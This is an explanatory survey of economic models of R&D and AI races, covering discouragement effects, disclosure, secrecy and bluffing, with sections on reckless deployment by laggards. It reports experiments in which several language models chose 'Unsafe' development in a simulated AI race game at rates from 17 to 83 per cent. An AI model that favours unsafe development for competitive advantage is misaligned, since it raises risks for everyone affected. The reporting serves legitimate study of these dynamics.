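The solution starts from the end. When both firms have one breakthrough, the next one wins the prize, so V₁ = 1 and V₂ = 0. With equal efforts, V = 1/2 − h/4, and combining this with h = 1 − V gives h = 2/3 and V = 1/3. Feeding that value into the equations for the earlier positions gives the rest:

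| Breakthroughs so far | Firm's effort | Value of its position |
|---|---|---|
| Neither firm has one | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Only the rival has one | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Only this firm has one | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Both have one | 0.67 | 0.33 |

A firm with no breakthrough cuts its effort by about 30 per cent when its rival announces one. This *discouragement effect* arises because a breakthrough of its own would now only bring the firm level, a position worth 0.33. Before the announcement, it would have put the firm ahead, a position worth 0.62. The laggard still wins about one race in five.

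A firm that already has a breakthrough responds to the same announcement by raising its effort about 76 per cent, because it had been expecting to win and now has much more to lose by being slow. The announcement therefore discourages a distant rival but spurs a close one. A leader that cannot tell how far its rival has got does not know which response to expect.

Grossman and Shapiro proved that, for any cost of effort that rises ever more steeply, the leader works harder than the laggard and both speed up if the laggard catches up. *Racing with Uncertainty* similarly found that the leader makes the greater effort and that efforts rise as the gap narrows. Kocourek (2021), in *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race*, proved the discouragement effect for the quadratic cost used here. The effect is less certain with other costs, because the laggard has less to gain from its next breakthrough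 but also has a reason to speed up if the leader does.

Grossman and Shapiro varied the prize, the costs and the discount rate widely in simulations, and the laggard never sped up. But they also constructed a case in which it does. Firms in this case have only two speeds, a free slow one and a costly fast one, and each is content to go slowly as long as its rival does. After the first breakthrough, both switch to the fast speed. A visible lead can therefore spur a distant laggard if it ends a period of mutual restraint.

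Preemption returns if firms must pay to stay in the race. Suppose each firm pays 0.05 per unit of time. By Grossman and Shapiro's equations, the laggard then quits as soon as its rival has a breakthrough, as it would at any cost above about 0.043. Because the first breakthrough now decides the race, both firms compete hardest before either has a lead, starting with an effort of 0.52 instead of 0.36. Once the laggard quits, the leader slows to 0.32.

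In the same equations, helping a laggard catch up can reduce the combined value of the two firms' positions. In the race without running costs, the leader's and laggard's positions are worth about 0.70 together. If the leader shares its breakthrough, each position is worth 0.33, for a total of 0.67. The laggard saves the expense of repeating the work, but the extra competition costs the pair more than that. Grossman and Shapiro found that sharing can pay when firms are in a hurry or when extra speed is very expensive. Even then, the leader would need a payment from the laggard because its own position loses value.

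### Races without a finishing line

The extra effort that close rivals make depends partly on the race having a final prize. In *A Perpetual Race to Stay Ahead*, Hörner (2004) studied two firms that innovate indefinitely, with the leader earning more for as long as it stays ahead. Competition there is generally not fiercest when the firms are closest. A firm invests when it is far enough ahead to secure its lead for a long time, and also when it is behind and wants to regain the lead.

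The difference comes from what a large lead is worth. In a race with a finishing line, the leader wants to finish, and discouraging the laggard only helps it get there. A perpetual race has no final win, so the leader's main reward is a rival that has stopped trying. A leader that is already comfortably ahead may therefore work hard to widen the gap.

Competition in AI has elements of both an ongoing race and a race with a finishing line. Companies release one model after another and earn money while they are in front, as in Hörner's race. But a company or state that expects some level of capability to bring a lasting advantage will treat that level as a finishing line. Two laggards that disagree about which race they are in could therefore respond differently to the same announcement.

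### When a laggard deploys too early

In these economic models, a discouraged laggard is harmless. In a race for a dangerous technology, it may instead be able to use what it already has before it understands it properly. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, modelled this choice for two states with basic, intermediate or full knowledge of a technology. Each can see the other's level. In every period, a state may wait and perhaps learn more, or deploy any version that its knowledge allows. Deploying a version at the limit of its knowledge is riskier than deploying a more modest one, except that a state with full knowledge cannot cause a disaster.

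In one set of parameters, a state that deploys at the limit of its knowledge causes a disaster 11 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent if it deploys one level below that limit. Suppose an attempt with the basic version ends the race, in either disaster or victory, 14 per cent of the time. In 100 attempts, a laggard with basic knowledge would then cause 11 disasters and win 3 times, while a leader with intermediate knowledge deploying the same version would cause 1 disaster and win 13 times.

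If new knowledge arrives too slowly to matter, the laggard has to decide whether to leave the field to the leader. When the leader's attempt ends the race, it succeeds 13 times in 14, and the laggard's payoff from a rival's safe victory is 1 − e. When the laggard's own attempt ends it, the laggard wins 3 times in 14. It therefore prefers to gamble when

3/14 > (13/14)(1 − e), which is the same as e > 10/13, or about 0.77

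If the laggard gambles, each side's attempts are equally likely to end the race, and the overall risk of disaster is about 43 per cent. The risk is about 7 per cent if the laggard waits, and about the same if it catches up, because it can then deploy the basic version as safely as the leader does.

The laggard's capability matters as well as its enmity. If its basic version would win in only 1 of 100 attempts and cause a disaster in 11, the laggard gambles only when e is above about 0.91. The most dangerous laggard is therefore a hostile one with a usable but poorly understood technology. When e is below about 0.14 in the main example, neither state deploys anything until one has full knowledge, so there is no risk.

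Stafford and colleagues give general conditions under which a gap is more dangerous than a tie if enmity is high and the laggard is capable, but less dangerous if enmity is moderate or the laggard is weak. Higher enmity never reduces the risk. One of the conditions is that the more careful kind of deployment carries a low risk.

This qualifies the finding from the one-shot race that a wider gap is always safer, because here the laggard can act repeatedly and a failed attempt can harm everyone.

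Safety research can also change the laggard's decision. In another example, with e at 0.3, Stafford and colleagues found that both states deploy their most powerful versions whenever the chance of disaster from doing so is below about 17 per cent. Between 17 and 20 per cent, the laggard holds back. A safety improvement that lowers the risk of one deployment from just above 17 per cent to just below it can therefore raise the overall risk, because the laggard becomes willing to deploy. Larger improvements reduce the overall risk. This is a reason for caution about sharing a partial fix, although at high enmity the laggard may already be willing to deploy, in which case the fix lowers the risk.

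Stafford and colleagues point out that outside countries could in principle make such a race safer by helping the laggard catch up or by helping the leader pull away. They caution that it may work better to reduce enmity, or to use rewards and penalties to dissuade both states from deploying a particularly risky technology.

Their model holds the speed of learning fixed, so it leaves out the discouragement effect. Combining the two suggests that a laggard that sees a large lead may cut its research and so stay in the position where gambling is most tempting. It would stop competing to understand the technology but could still use it. No model described here includes both the choice of how much to research and the choice of whether to gamble, so this is a conjecture.

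### Laboratory races

Experiments with people mostly support the prediction that close races are the most intense. Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, paired subjects at random, let them see the full state of the race, and varied who started ahead and how far away the target was. Average effort was highest when players were tied, lower for leaders and lowest for laggards, and those who started behind won less often. The laggards' low effort is consistent with the discouragement effect. Technical help from a rival's work raised investment in the next round, so such spillovers could partly offset discouragement.

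*Understanding perpetual R&D races* (Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo, 2010) describes an experiment on races without a finishing line. It used settings in which, in theory, small changes should decide whether competition continues or one firm becomes entrenched as leader. The subjects' behaviour changed much less than the theory predicted, and in most settings one player became entrenched. In the 2008 working paper on the experiment, subjects invested most when they were close to their rivals, and a wish to beat the other player explained little of this. The results fitted a model in which people are more likely to choose better options but do not always choose them. Exact thresholds like those calculated above are therefore a poor guide to what people will do, even where the theory predicts the direction of the response correctly.

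These experiments measure effort rather than safety. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* added a safety choice. Pairs of participants, recruited online, played as rival companies. In each round, Safe development moved a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe development by 1.5. Depending on the rival's choice, Unsafe also earned 2.4 or 2 points immediately, compared with 1 or 0.6 for Safe. After five rounds, the race had a 20 per cent chance of ending at the close of each round, and the company in front when it ended won 100 points. A winner could then lose everything, and the probability of this rose with its share of Unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

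Players chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 60 per cent as when it was 90 per cent, so the experiment did not show the effect the researchers set out to test. The result about falling behind came from a later search through the data, covering 2,888 decisions by 338 people. When both players had just chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe fell by about a quarter for each extra step in their lead. This result is barely significant by the usual statistical test, and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out each player's first move. For players who had just chosen Unsafe while their rival chose Safe, the estimated effect is slightly in the opposite direction.

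Laggards in this game may also have been reckless for a simpler reason. Only a company that won or tied could suffer the setback, so a player who expected to lose could collect the higher payments for Unsafe development without risk, even with no hope of catching up. The evidence for imitation is clearer. When the players were level and the participant had last chosen Safe, an Unsafe move by the rival raised the odds of an Unsafe reply by about 80 per cent. Participants seem to have responded more to their rival's last move than to the size of its lead.

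*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with the human players in the same race. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time. The seven models ranged from 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33 per cent. Individual people varied widely, while most models kept to a narrow range of behaviour.

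The rival's last move was the best predictor of the next choice for people and for Claude Sonnet 5, but for GPT-5-nano the best predictor was the gap. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33 per cent of the time when it was last and 20 per cent when it was leading. Position made almost no difference to GPT-5.4-nano, which chose Unsafe 87 per cent of the time when last and 84 per cent when leading. When Pham and colleagues instructed GPT-5-nano to favour risk, the leaders became the more reckless group. Unsafe moves also put players in front, so leading may not have made the model reckless.

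A model can make a plausible move without understanding the race. Pham and colleagues tested understanding in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time. The result may not hold for much stronger models, but it is a reason to check their understanding before treating their choices as strategy.

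Neither AI race experiment varied what the players knew. Every person and every model could see the rival's progress and past choices throughout, and Kassab and Xie's subjects also had complete information. These results are evidence about how competitors respond to a lead they can see, but they cannot show whether the same competitors would have taken more or less care if the lead had been hidden.

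## When a leader reveals provable progress and when it keeps it secret

A leader can often choose between keeping a breakthrough secret and making a *verifiable disclosure*, which means revealing evidence that it could not produce if its claim were false. A drug company, for instance, can publish audited trial results without giving away the formula. Kocourek gives the examples of Samsung's video of a working folding phone and SpaceX's public rocket launches. When the evidence proves the claim, the leader only has to decide whether it wants its rival to know.

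### What silence conveys

A well-known argument implies that competitors with proof will almost always show it. Suppose that a laboratory's capability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, that it can prove its level for free, and that it wants its rival's estimate to be as high as possible. If every laboratory stayed silent, the rival would estimate 50, so any laboratory above 50 would do better to prove its level. Once those laboratories do so, the rival knows that a silent laboratory is below 50 and lowers its estimate to 25. Laboratories between 25 and 50 then do better to prove their levels too, and the same reasoning repeats until the rival takes silence as proof of the lowest capability.

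Economists call this *unravelling*. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) traces it to work by Viscusi, Milgrom and Sanford Grossman between 1978 and 1981. (The two-breakthrough patent race is the work of a different economist, Gene Grossman.) The defender with the AI adviser faced a small version of the same problem.

Unravelling can stop early if disclosure has a drawback. Suppose proving its level is as bad for a laboratory as a 10-point drop in the rival's estimate. A laboratory at level τ is indifferent between disclosing and staying silent when τ − 10 equals the estimate for silent laboratories, which is τ/2, so τ = 20. Laboratories below 20 stay silent, and the rival estimates their capability at 10. If disclosing is as bad as a drop of 50 points or more, no laboratory discloses.

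Unravelling also stops early if some laboratories have no evidence and cannot prove that they have none. If half of all laboratories have no test results, those with results below about 41 can hide among them by staying silent. If only a fifth have none, the cut-off falls to about 31, because a silent laboratory is more likely to be hiding a poor result.

Bertomeu and colleagues treat both obstacles as a disclosure cost that only the sender knows, with a lack of evidence equivalent to an infinite cost. A rival that sees silence cannot tell whether the sender has a poor result or a high cost. The model also helps explain why companies often publish bad news in their earnings forecasts, because a company may disclose a poor result if its cost is low or if it would be penalised for silence. If silence might conceal an extreme failure, rivals' estimate of a silent sender's result can be so low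 that every sender prefers to disclose despite the cost.

*Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026) shows that when disclosure is costly, each sender discloses less if it expects the others to disclose more. A government that consults a second laboratory may therefore learn less from the first.

A leader in a race may prefer to seem weak when its rival is close behind, because news of a breakthrough discourages a distant rival but spurs a close one. If laboratories could prove that they had made no breakthrough, unravelling would work in reverse: those without one would prove it, and rivals would infer success from silence. But a laboratory can hardly prove that it is hiding nothing, so a successful one can stay silent and look like the rest.

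### Revealing a breakthrough that gives no help

Kocourek studied this choice in the race where a firm needs two breakthroughs to win. Each firm now sees only its own progress and effort. At the start, both know that neither has a breakthrough. As time passes, it becomes more likely that the rival has made its first. But a rival that made its first breakthrough long ago would probably have won by now, so a continuing race is evidence against an early success.

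Let p be a firm's estimate of the chance that its rival has one breakthrough, and let e₀ and e₁ be the rival's effort without and with one. Bayes' rule gives the rate at which p changes:

dp/dt = (1 − p)(e₀ − p × e₁)

The estimate p rises from zero and levels off at e₀/e₁, which is below 1. With no discounting and the prize and costs used earlier for this race, it levels off at 0.58.

A firm without a breakthrough gradually reduces its effort as it comes to believe that it is behind. In the same example, its effort falls towards 0.31. When it makes its first breakthrough, its effort jumps and then keeps rising towards 0.54 as a close race becomes more likely. Both figures lie between the efforts the firm would choose if it knew its rival's position.

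Suppose that a firm, A, can prove its first breakthrough at no cost and without giving its rival, B, any technical help. If B has already proved a breakthrough, A never reveals its own. B works hardest when it is certain that the race is level, so proof from A would only make B work harder.

When neither firm has revealed anything, proof of A's breakthrough slows B down if B has none, but makes B work harder if it already has one, or once it makes one. Revealing also leaves A less well informed than B, which now knows A's position and will never reveal its own. Kocourek shows that when both firms have one breakthrough and only A's is public, B works harder than A and is better off.

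The balance depends on how difficult the research is, which Kocourek measures as

difficulty = (cost of effort × discount rate) / prize

| Difficulty | What a firm does after its first breakthrough, if its rival has revealed nothing |
|---|---|
| Below about 0.111 | Never reveals it |
| Between about 0.111 and 0.171 | Reveals it with some probability until a deadline, then never |
| Above about 0.171 | Reveals it at once |

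Announcing a breakthrough gives A a long period of reduced competition when research is hard, because B will probably go a long time without a breakthrough of its own. If research is easy, B will soon catch up, and the announcement will then hurt A. A firm reveals its breakthrough at once if, without rivals, it could expect to earn less than 26.3 per cent of the prize, and never reveals it if it could expect to earn more than 34.8 per cent. The worked example of a race with public progress had no discounting, so its difficulty was zero, and a firm free to choose would never announce its first breakthrough in that race.

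At intermediate difficulty, a firm gains by revealing a breakthrough if it expects its rival to stay silent, but if it expects the rival to reveal, it would rather wait and become the better-informed firm. In equilibrium, each firm therefore reveals a new breakthrough only some of the time. The probability of revealing falls as the race goes on, because the rival is increasingly likely to have succeeded too, and eventually both firms stay silent permanently.

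Differences between the firms make it easier to predict which will reveal a breakthrough. In Kocourek's example, the prize and discount rate are both 1, and one firm has an effort cost of 0.1 while its rival has a cost of 0.2. Until a deadline, the low-cost firm reveals any breakthrough immediately, while the high-cost firm never reveals one. So a firm gains most from proving its lead when its rival will be slow to catch up. A firm is also more willing to reveal if rivals already suspect it has a head start.

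Firms do better when they can choose whether to reveal a breakthrough than when a rule forces them to reveal every one, and at least as well as when they cannot reveal any. If the only options are full secrecy and mandatory disclosure, they prefer secrecy when difficulty is below about 0.146. If only the first successful firm reveals, firms do better than under mandatory disclosure at any difficulty, and better than under secrecy unless difficulty is below about 0.033. Between 0.033 and 0.171, firms that are free to choose therefore reveal less than would benefit them, and a reward for revealing could help them.

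The differences are small, around one per cent of a firm's expected payoff or less, and exclude effects on anyone outside the race. A policymaker who cares about accidents or the speed of discovery could reasonably rank the rules differently.

### Revealing results that help the rival

In Kocourek's model, firms can prove their success without teaching their rivals anything. But evidence of success usually reveals some of the method, and this technical help to the rival is called the *spillover*. In *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results*, a 2004 working paper published as an article in 2008, Gill asked when a leader would disclose despite the spillover.

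In Gill's model, the leader has finished the first stage of its research and the laggard has not. Each firm's result is a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and better results tend to lead to better products. A firm must then pay a development cost c to continue. If only one firm continues, it keeps the full value of its product. If both continue, each keeps only a share α of its product's value, so a low α means strong competition.

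If the leader discloses a result xₐ and the laggard's own result x_b is lower, the laggard's result improves to

x_b + s(xₐ − x_b)

where s is the size of the spillover, between 0 and 1.

Disclosure costs the leader a small amount, which would be wasted if it were about to quit. Disclosing therefore shows that it intends to continue, and this may persuade the laggard to leave. The leader's choice depends on c and α:

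| Conditions | What the leader does |
|---|---|
| Cheap development: c ≤ α/2 | Always continues and never discloses |
| Moderate cost, weak competition: α/2 < c < α and α > 1/2 | Quits with poor results, discloses middling ones, and hides very good ones unless spillovers are low |
| Moderate cost, strong competition: α/2 < c ≤ 1/2 and α ≤ 1/2 | Always continues and never discloses |
| High cost: c ≥ α and c > 1/2 | Quits with poor results and discloses all others |

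When development is cheap, the laggard will continue whatever it learns, so disclosure can only help the laggard. When development is expensive, a laggard that knows the leader is continuing always quits. The leader can then disclose safely, because a laggard that has quit cannot use the spillover.

When competition is strong and costs are moderate, the leader keeps its progress secret for a different reason. A laggard that expects the leader to continue becomes very cautious, which makes continuing worthwhile for the leader even with a poor result. The laggard can work this out, so it assumes that a silent leader is continuing. It would learn nothing new about the leader's intentions from disclosure and would only gain technical help.

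In the remaining case, where competition is weak and costs are moderate, the leader's choice depends on how good its result is. For example, when c = 0.6, α = 0.8 and s = 0.5, a laggard that knows the leader is continuing will continue only if its own result is at least 0.5. If the leader is silent, the laggard needs only 1/3, because the leader may have quit. In equilibrium, the leader quits if its result is below 1/3, discloses the result if it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and continues in secret if it is higher.

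If a leader with a result of 0.5 discloses it instead of staying silent, the probability that the laggard continues falls from 67 to 50 per cent, because the laggard now knows that it faces competition, and a result of 0.5 cannot lift a weaker laggard above the level it needs. If the leader's result is 0.8, disclosure raises the probability from 67 to 80 per cent, because it lifts any laggard with a result of at least 0.2 to the required level.

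In this example, a silent leader is equally likely to have quit or to have an excellent result. In unravelling, by contrast, silence is always bad news about the sender. A laggard would therefore be seriously mistaken to assume that a silent leader has failed.

The leader keeps more of its results secret when spillovers are larger. When the spillover s is 0.8, it discloses only results between about 0.33 and 0.54. When s is 0.375 or less, there is an equilibrium in which it discloses every result good enough to continue with. A leader that can prove its success while revealing little of its method should therefore be more open about its best work.

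Gill gives Boeing's 7E7 airliner, later the 787, as a possible example of disclosure used to signal commitment. In January 2003 Boeing gave the aircraft a development name and said that doing so signalled its commitment to build the plane. In the following months it released technical details, including its choice of composites for the wings and fuselage. Boeing may also have wanted to attract customers, so the case is consistent with the model but does not confirm it.

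Even an announcement without technical detail can help a rival by showing that something is possible. *Competition and the Strategic Disclosure of Innovation* (Angenendt and Ganglmair, 2025) models a leader that announces a pending patent application without explaining the invention. If the laggard's research is very similar, the leader's success makes the laggard more confident that it will succeed too, and it may invest more. If the research is less similar, the laggard gains less confidence and worries more about infringing the leader's patent, so the announcement can deter it.

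Press releases by American firms support this prediction. Angenendt and Ganglmair found more announcements of patent applications in industries where firms did less similar research, as measured by how similar their products were. Announcements were also more common in industries where a firm tends to cut back when its rival expands. The pattern suggests that firms consider what their rivals will infer, though it does not show that any particular announcement deterred a rival.

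### Why large prizes favour secrecy

A larger prize has the same effect as easier research in Kocourek's measure of difficulty, so it makes firms less willing to reveal their progress. *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a model where a leader can sell its discovery to its rival.

Two firms race to develop a product such as a vaccine. Each can use an old method immediately or first search for a faster one. A firm that finds the faster method can patent it and license it to its rival for a fee, or keep it secret and use it alone.

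Sharing the method brings the product sooner and raises the firms' combined profit. But by patenting it, the leader also reveals to the rival that it has the faster method. Under some conditions, the rival's best response is to stop searching and start developing the product by the old method. The leader then cannot charge more for a licence than the rival would gain by using the faster method instead of the old one. If the leader says nothing, the rival may waste time searching for a method the leader already has.

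Suppose the old method takes 12 months on average, while finding the new one takes 6 months and using it takes another 2.4. Suppose also that a firm which has found the method independently can keep using it even if its rival patents it, a right known as a *prior-use defence*. By Kim and Poggi's formula, a firm then patents and licenses its discovery only if the prize is less than 5.8 times the project's annual running cost. As the prize grows, the licence fee becomes less attractive compared with winning the race alone, because part of the fee comes from savings in running costs, which do not grow with the prize.

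The strength of the prior-use defence matters as much as the prize. If the defence succeeds no more than 75 per cent of the time in this example, the firm shares its discovery however large the prize is, because keeping its method secret would put it at greater risk of losing the right to use it. When both the prize and the chance of a successful defence are high enough, neither firm patents, and the product takes longer to arrive. Kim and Poggi conclude that governments should be wary of letting the rewards for winning become too large.

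States racing for a weapon cannot rely on a court to enforce a licence, so they lack this model's main incentive for sharing. If they also regard the race as decisive, they have a further reason to keep their progress secret.

### Why the time of a discovery matters

A leader's willingness to disclose can also change during a race, even if its technology and rewards do not. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (Song and Zhao, 2018) models two firms working on a first stage that may turn out to be impossible. The first firm to disclose a solution gets the credit, but both can then work on the final product. A firm that keeps its solution secret can work on the final product alone, but must share the credit if its rival also finds the solution.

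In the worked example, the credit is worth 1 and the final product 0.2. The firms initially believe there is an 80 per cent chance that the first stage is possible, and each pays 0.8 per unit of time to work on it. If it is possible, a firm solves it in one unit of time on average. In equilibrium, a firm discloses a solution found before time 0.103, hides one found between 0.103 and 0.294, and quits at 0.294 if it has found nothing.

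A firm that discloses its solution when its rival has none can expect 1.1, which is the full credit plus an even chance of the final reward. If it hides the solution and the rival quits, it gets both in full, for a total of 1.2. Early in the race, the rival still has time to find the solution too, so taking the credit at once is safer. Near the quitting time, secrecy is better because the rival is about to give up and disclosure would keep it in the race.

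If the cost of research falls to 0.2 per unit of time, the firms persist longer. They stop disclosing results at 1.346 and quit at 1.537. The period of secrecy is still about 0.19, because its length depends on the rewards and the speed of research rather than on the cost. A competitor that stops announcing results late in a race may therefore still be producing them.

Secrecy can also delay disclosure in races where nobody is about to quit. In *Preemption Games with Private Information*, Hopenhayn and Squintani (2011) consider firms that each keep improving an invention until one files a patent and ends the race. A firm that waits can patent something more valuable, but its rival may patent first. Neither can see how good the other's invention has become. As time passes, each firm worries more that its rival is nearly ready, so it becomes willing to patent a less valuable invention.

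If progress were public, firms would rush to patent much sooner. Each would patent early for fear that its rival was about to, which would give the rival a reason to patent earlier still. Hopenhayn and Squintani show that, under fairly general conditions, races last longer when progress is private.

Stronger patent rights do not always lead firms to disclose sooner. They raise the value of the invention a firm already has, but also the value of the improvements it might make by waiting. When research is expensive compared with developing the invention for sale, the second effect can be larger, so firms delay disclosure.

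Over time, firms become less open in Song and Zhao's model but more willing to patent in Hopenhayn and Squintani's. The models differ in what a leader expects from a silent rival. If the rival seems likely to give up, the leader gains by staying quiet, but if the rival seems likely to finish first, the leader has to patent.

### Exits and hidden failures

A competitor also reveals information when it leaves the race. In Moscarini and Squintani (2010), *Competitive experimentation with private information*, two firms each receive a private indication of whether a project is feasible, and each can see only whether the other is still working. While its rival stays, a firm can infer that the rival's indication was good enough to justify staying, which encourages the firm to continue.

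When the rival quits, the firm learns how poor the rival's private indication was. Its confidence drops suddenly, and it may quit at once and regret not having left earlier. Moscarini and Squintani call this the *survivor's curse*. It can cause two firms to leave almost together even if their costs are very different, whereas with public indications they would leave at different times. A firm can also regret quitting when it then sees its better-informed rival carry on.

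The "fifth-generation" computer programmes of the 1980s have been cited as a possible case of rival teams relying on each other's hidden information. Japan, the United States, Britain and a European consortium all pursued hardware that would perform many calculations in parallel, and all abandoned this research around the early 1990s. But everyone could see that the few machines they built had sold poorly, so the near-simultaneous exits are weak evidence of such reliance.

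A firm with better information can do worse than a less informed rival. Awaya and Krishna (2019) study a race between an established firm and a start-up in which the established firm knows more about whether the innovation is feasible. They find an equilibrium in which the start-up wins more often and earns more, because the established firm has less reason to learn from its rival's behaviour.

Firms have a particularly strong reason to hide failures. *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition* (Akcigit and Liu, 2013; published as an article in 2016) models two firms working on a risky but promising line of research, with a safe but less valuable line also available. If one firm discovers that the risky line is a dead end, it quietly switches to the safe one while its rival keeps working on something that cannot succeed. The firm gains by keeping quiet, however little the safe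 line is worth, because it faces no competition there until its rival also switches.

Hiding dead ends wastes rivals' work and can also lead them to abandon research that would have succeeded. Suppose a firm gives the risky line a 60 per cent chance of being sound, and its rival produces one result a year on average on whichever line it pursues. If the rival reported failures as well as successes, a year without news would not change the firm's estimate. But if the rival hides dead ends, the lack of news might mean that it has found one and moved on. After a year without news, the firm's estimate falls to about 43 per cent, and it may switch to the safe line even though the risky one would have worked. Akcigit and Liu find that the less productive firm is the one that switches too early.

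The main practical example is drug development, where companies often test and reject the same compounds without learning of each other's failures. The paper proposes that a third party collect payments from the firms in advance and use the money to reward any firm that promptly reports a dead end. The reward must at least match what the firm would gain by letting its rival continue.

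## Unproved claims, costly demonstrations and bluffing

The leader in a race often cannot prove what it has achieved, or could prove it only by revealing its method. It can still make a claim that its rival may doubt, or do something expensive that a weaker competitor would be unlikely to copy. Either can be a *bluff*, meant to make a rival believe in a capability that the sender lacks. Nikita Khrushchev's claims about Soviet missiles in the late 1950s are a famous example.

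### Claims that cost nothing

Cheap talk can convey information when the speaker and the listener want similar things. In 1982, the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much a speaker who knows a fact can convey to a listener who must act on it. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, summarise the main result, which is that each message covers an unbroken range of possible facts, so the listener learns the truth only approximately.

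Suppose a laboratory's capability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. It hopes to merge with a partner and wants the partner to overestimate its capability by 10 points. It does not want a larger overestimate, which might spoil the deal later. If the partner believed exact figures, the laboratory would always add 10, so exact figures cannot be credible. But the laboratory can credibly say "low" when its capability is below 30 and "high" when it is above. The partner then estimates 15 or 65. A laboratory at 30 would like an estimate of 40, which is halfway between the two, so it does not mind which word it uses. Laboratories on either side of 30 prefer the honest word. If the laboratory wanted to exaggerate by 25 points or more, the partner could learn nothing from its messages.

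A leader trying to discourage a laggard wants the laggard to rate the leader's capability as highly as possible, whatever the truth. Their interests therefore conflict too sharply for the laggard to believe even a rough, unproved claim.

### A bluffing game

The numbers in the following game are invented. Only the leader knows whether it is strong and likely to finish first, or weak and likely to fall behind. The laggard thinks there is a 0.4 chance that the leader is strong. It can concede and get nothing, or spend 0.3 on racing for a prize of 1. If it races, it has a 0.1 chance of beating a strong leader and a 0.6 chance of beating a weak one. The leader gets the prize if the laggard doesn't.

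| Leader's type | Laggard's payoff from racing | Leader's payoff if the laggard races | Leader's payoff if the laggard concedes | Leader's gain from deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Weak | 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.6 |

If the laggard believes that the leader is strong with probability p, it expects to get

−0.2p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 − 0.5p

from racing. It therefore concedes only if p is above 0.6. At its starting belief of 0.4, it expects to get 0.1 and races.

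Now suppose the leader can say "I am strong" at no cost. If saying this made the laggard more likely to concede, a weak leader would say it too. Every message that leaders send must therefore be equally likely to make the laggard concede. The laggard's belief that the leader is strong averages 0.4 across these messages, so at least one leaves it at 0.4 or lower, and the laggard races after hearing that one. It must then race after hearing any of the others, so the claim does not affect its decision.

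*Job Market Signaling* (1973), by the economist Michael Spence, explains how actions can convey information that words cannot, using the example of employers who cannot see how productive applicants are. If education takes less effort for productive people, they may be the only ones who find a degree worth getting. Employers can then treat a degree as evidence of productivity, even if the course taught nothing useful.

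Suppose the leader can hold a public demonstration, which costs a strong leader 0.02 and which a weak leader can fake for 0.3. If only strong leaders held demonstrations, the laggard would concede after every one, so a weak leader would be tempted to bluff, spending 0.3 to gain 0.6. But if every weak leader bluffed, a demonstration would leave the laggard's belief at 0.4. The laggard would then race, and the bluffers would have wasted their money.

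In equilibrium, the weak leader bluffs just often enough to leave the laggard undecided. If b is the probability that it bluffs, Bayes' rule requires

0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6b) = 0.6, so b = 0.44

The laggard concedes just often enough to leave the weak leader undecided too. If q is the probability that it concedes to a demonstration,

0.6q = 0.3, so q = 0.5

Demonstrations take place two thirds of the time and the laggard concedes to half of them, so the chance of a race falls from 1 to 0.67. Only the strong leader benefits. Its expected payoff rises from 0.90 to 0.93, while the weak leader's stays at 0.40 and the laggard's at 0.10.

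This equilibrium is *partly separating*. A leader that holds no demonstration reveals that it is weak, while one that holds a demonstration is probably strong but may be bluffing. In a fully *separating* equilibrium, strong and weak leaders would act differently and the laggard would learn which it faced. The game also has a *pooling* equilibrium, in which the laggard learns nothing because neither type of leader holds a demonstration, expecting the laggard to assume that any demonstration is fake. That assumption is hard to defend, since a strong leader would try a demonstration with at least a 20 per cent chance of success, whereas a weak one would need 50 per cent.

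The cost of faking determines how far the laggard can trust a demonstration:

| Cost of a fake | Weak leaders that bluff | Demonstrations the laggard concedes to | Chance of a race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.12 | None, as nobody demonstrates | None | 1 |
| 0.3 | 44% | 50% | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 44% | 83% | 0.44 |
| Above 0.6 | None | All | 0.60 |

Raising the cost of faking from 0.3 to 0.5 does not reduce bluffing. Weak leaders still bluff at the rate that leaves the laggard undecided, and the laggard concedes more often. Weak leaders stop bluffing only if the cost exceeds 0.6, the most they could gain from it.

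Races are also more common when demonstrations are honest than when a fake cost 0.5, because a successful bluff prevents a race that the laggard would have been right to enter. Honest demonstrations raise the laggard's expected payoff from 0.10 to 0.18, but someone who cared only about avoiding dangerous races might prefer to allow some bluffing.

A weak leader gains six times as much from deterring the laggard as a strong leader does, because the strong leader would probably win anyway. A strong leader therefore demonstrates its capability only if a fake costs more than six times as much as a real demonstration. Below that threshold, the laggard would concede too rarely to make a real demonstration worthwhile.

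All of this assumes that the laggard gives up when it believes the leader is strong. If the laggard would work harder instead, as a close rival did in the race with two breakthroughs, the leader has no reason to bluff in this way.

### Sunk costs and tied hands

The political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways for a government to make a threat credible. It can *sink costs* by paying for something in advance, whatever happens later, or it can *tie its hands* by ensuring that it will suffer if it fails to follow through, for example by making a public promise that voters would punish it for breaking. Slantchev (2004) argues that mobilising an army does both. The government pays for the mobilisation even if there is no war, and mobilising makes it more likely to win a war, which makes fighting more attractive.

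Fearon studied threats, where the hidden fact is how much a government cares about the dispute. A determined government will pay more to get its way, so even wasteful spending can show determination. In the bluffing game, however, the hidden fact is capability, and a weak leader will pay more for deterrence than a strong one. If a display cost both the same, the weak leader would match anything the strong one was willing to spend. Spending can therefore reveal capability only when it is more useful to a capable competitor than to a weak one. For example, a factory built for a new product is worth more to a firm that already has a working design.

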